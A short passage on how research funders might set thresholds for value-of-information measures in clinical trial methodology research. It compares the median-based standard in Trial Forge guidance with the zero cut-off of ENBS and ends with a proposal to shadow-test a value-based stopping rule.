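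Funders also lack a natural standard for a high value, because the measures have no upper limit. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises on research into how to run trials, uses a relative standard: it encourages more research on a recruitment method if the research could yield at least 4.71 extra recruits per 1,000 trial participants, the median for the methods it covers. This is easy to apply, but about half the methods will pass a median however much researchers already know. The ENBS has a more meaningful cut-off of zero, provided the funder trusts the estimates of the study's cost and of how many patients it will help.

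Flight and colleagues suggest that a funder could run a value-based stopping rule alongside a conventional trial, recording when the rule would have stopped the trial without using it to control recruitment. This would show whether the data arrive in time and how much the extra analyses cost, with little risk to the trial.
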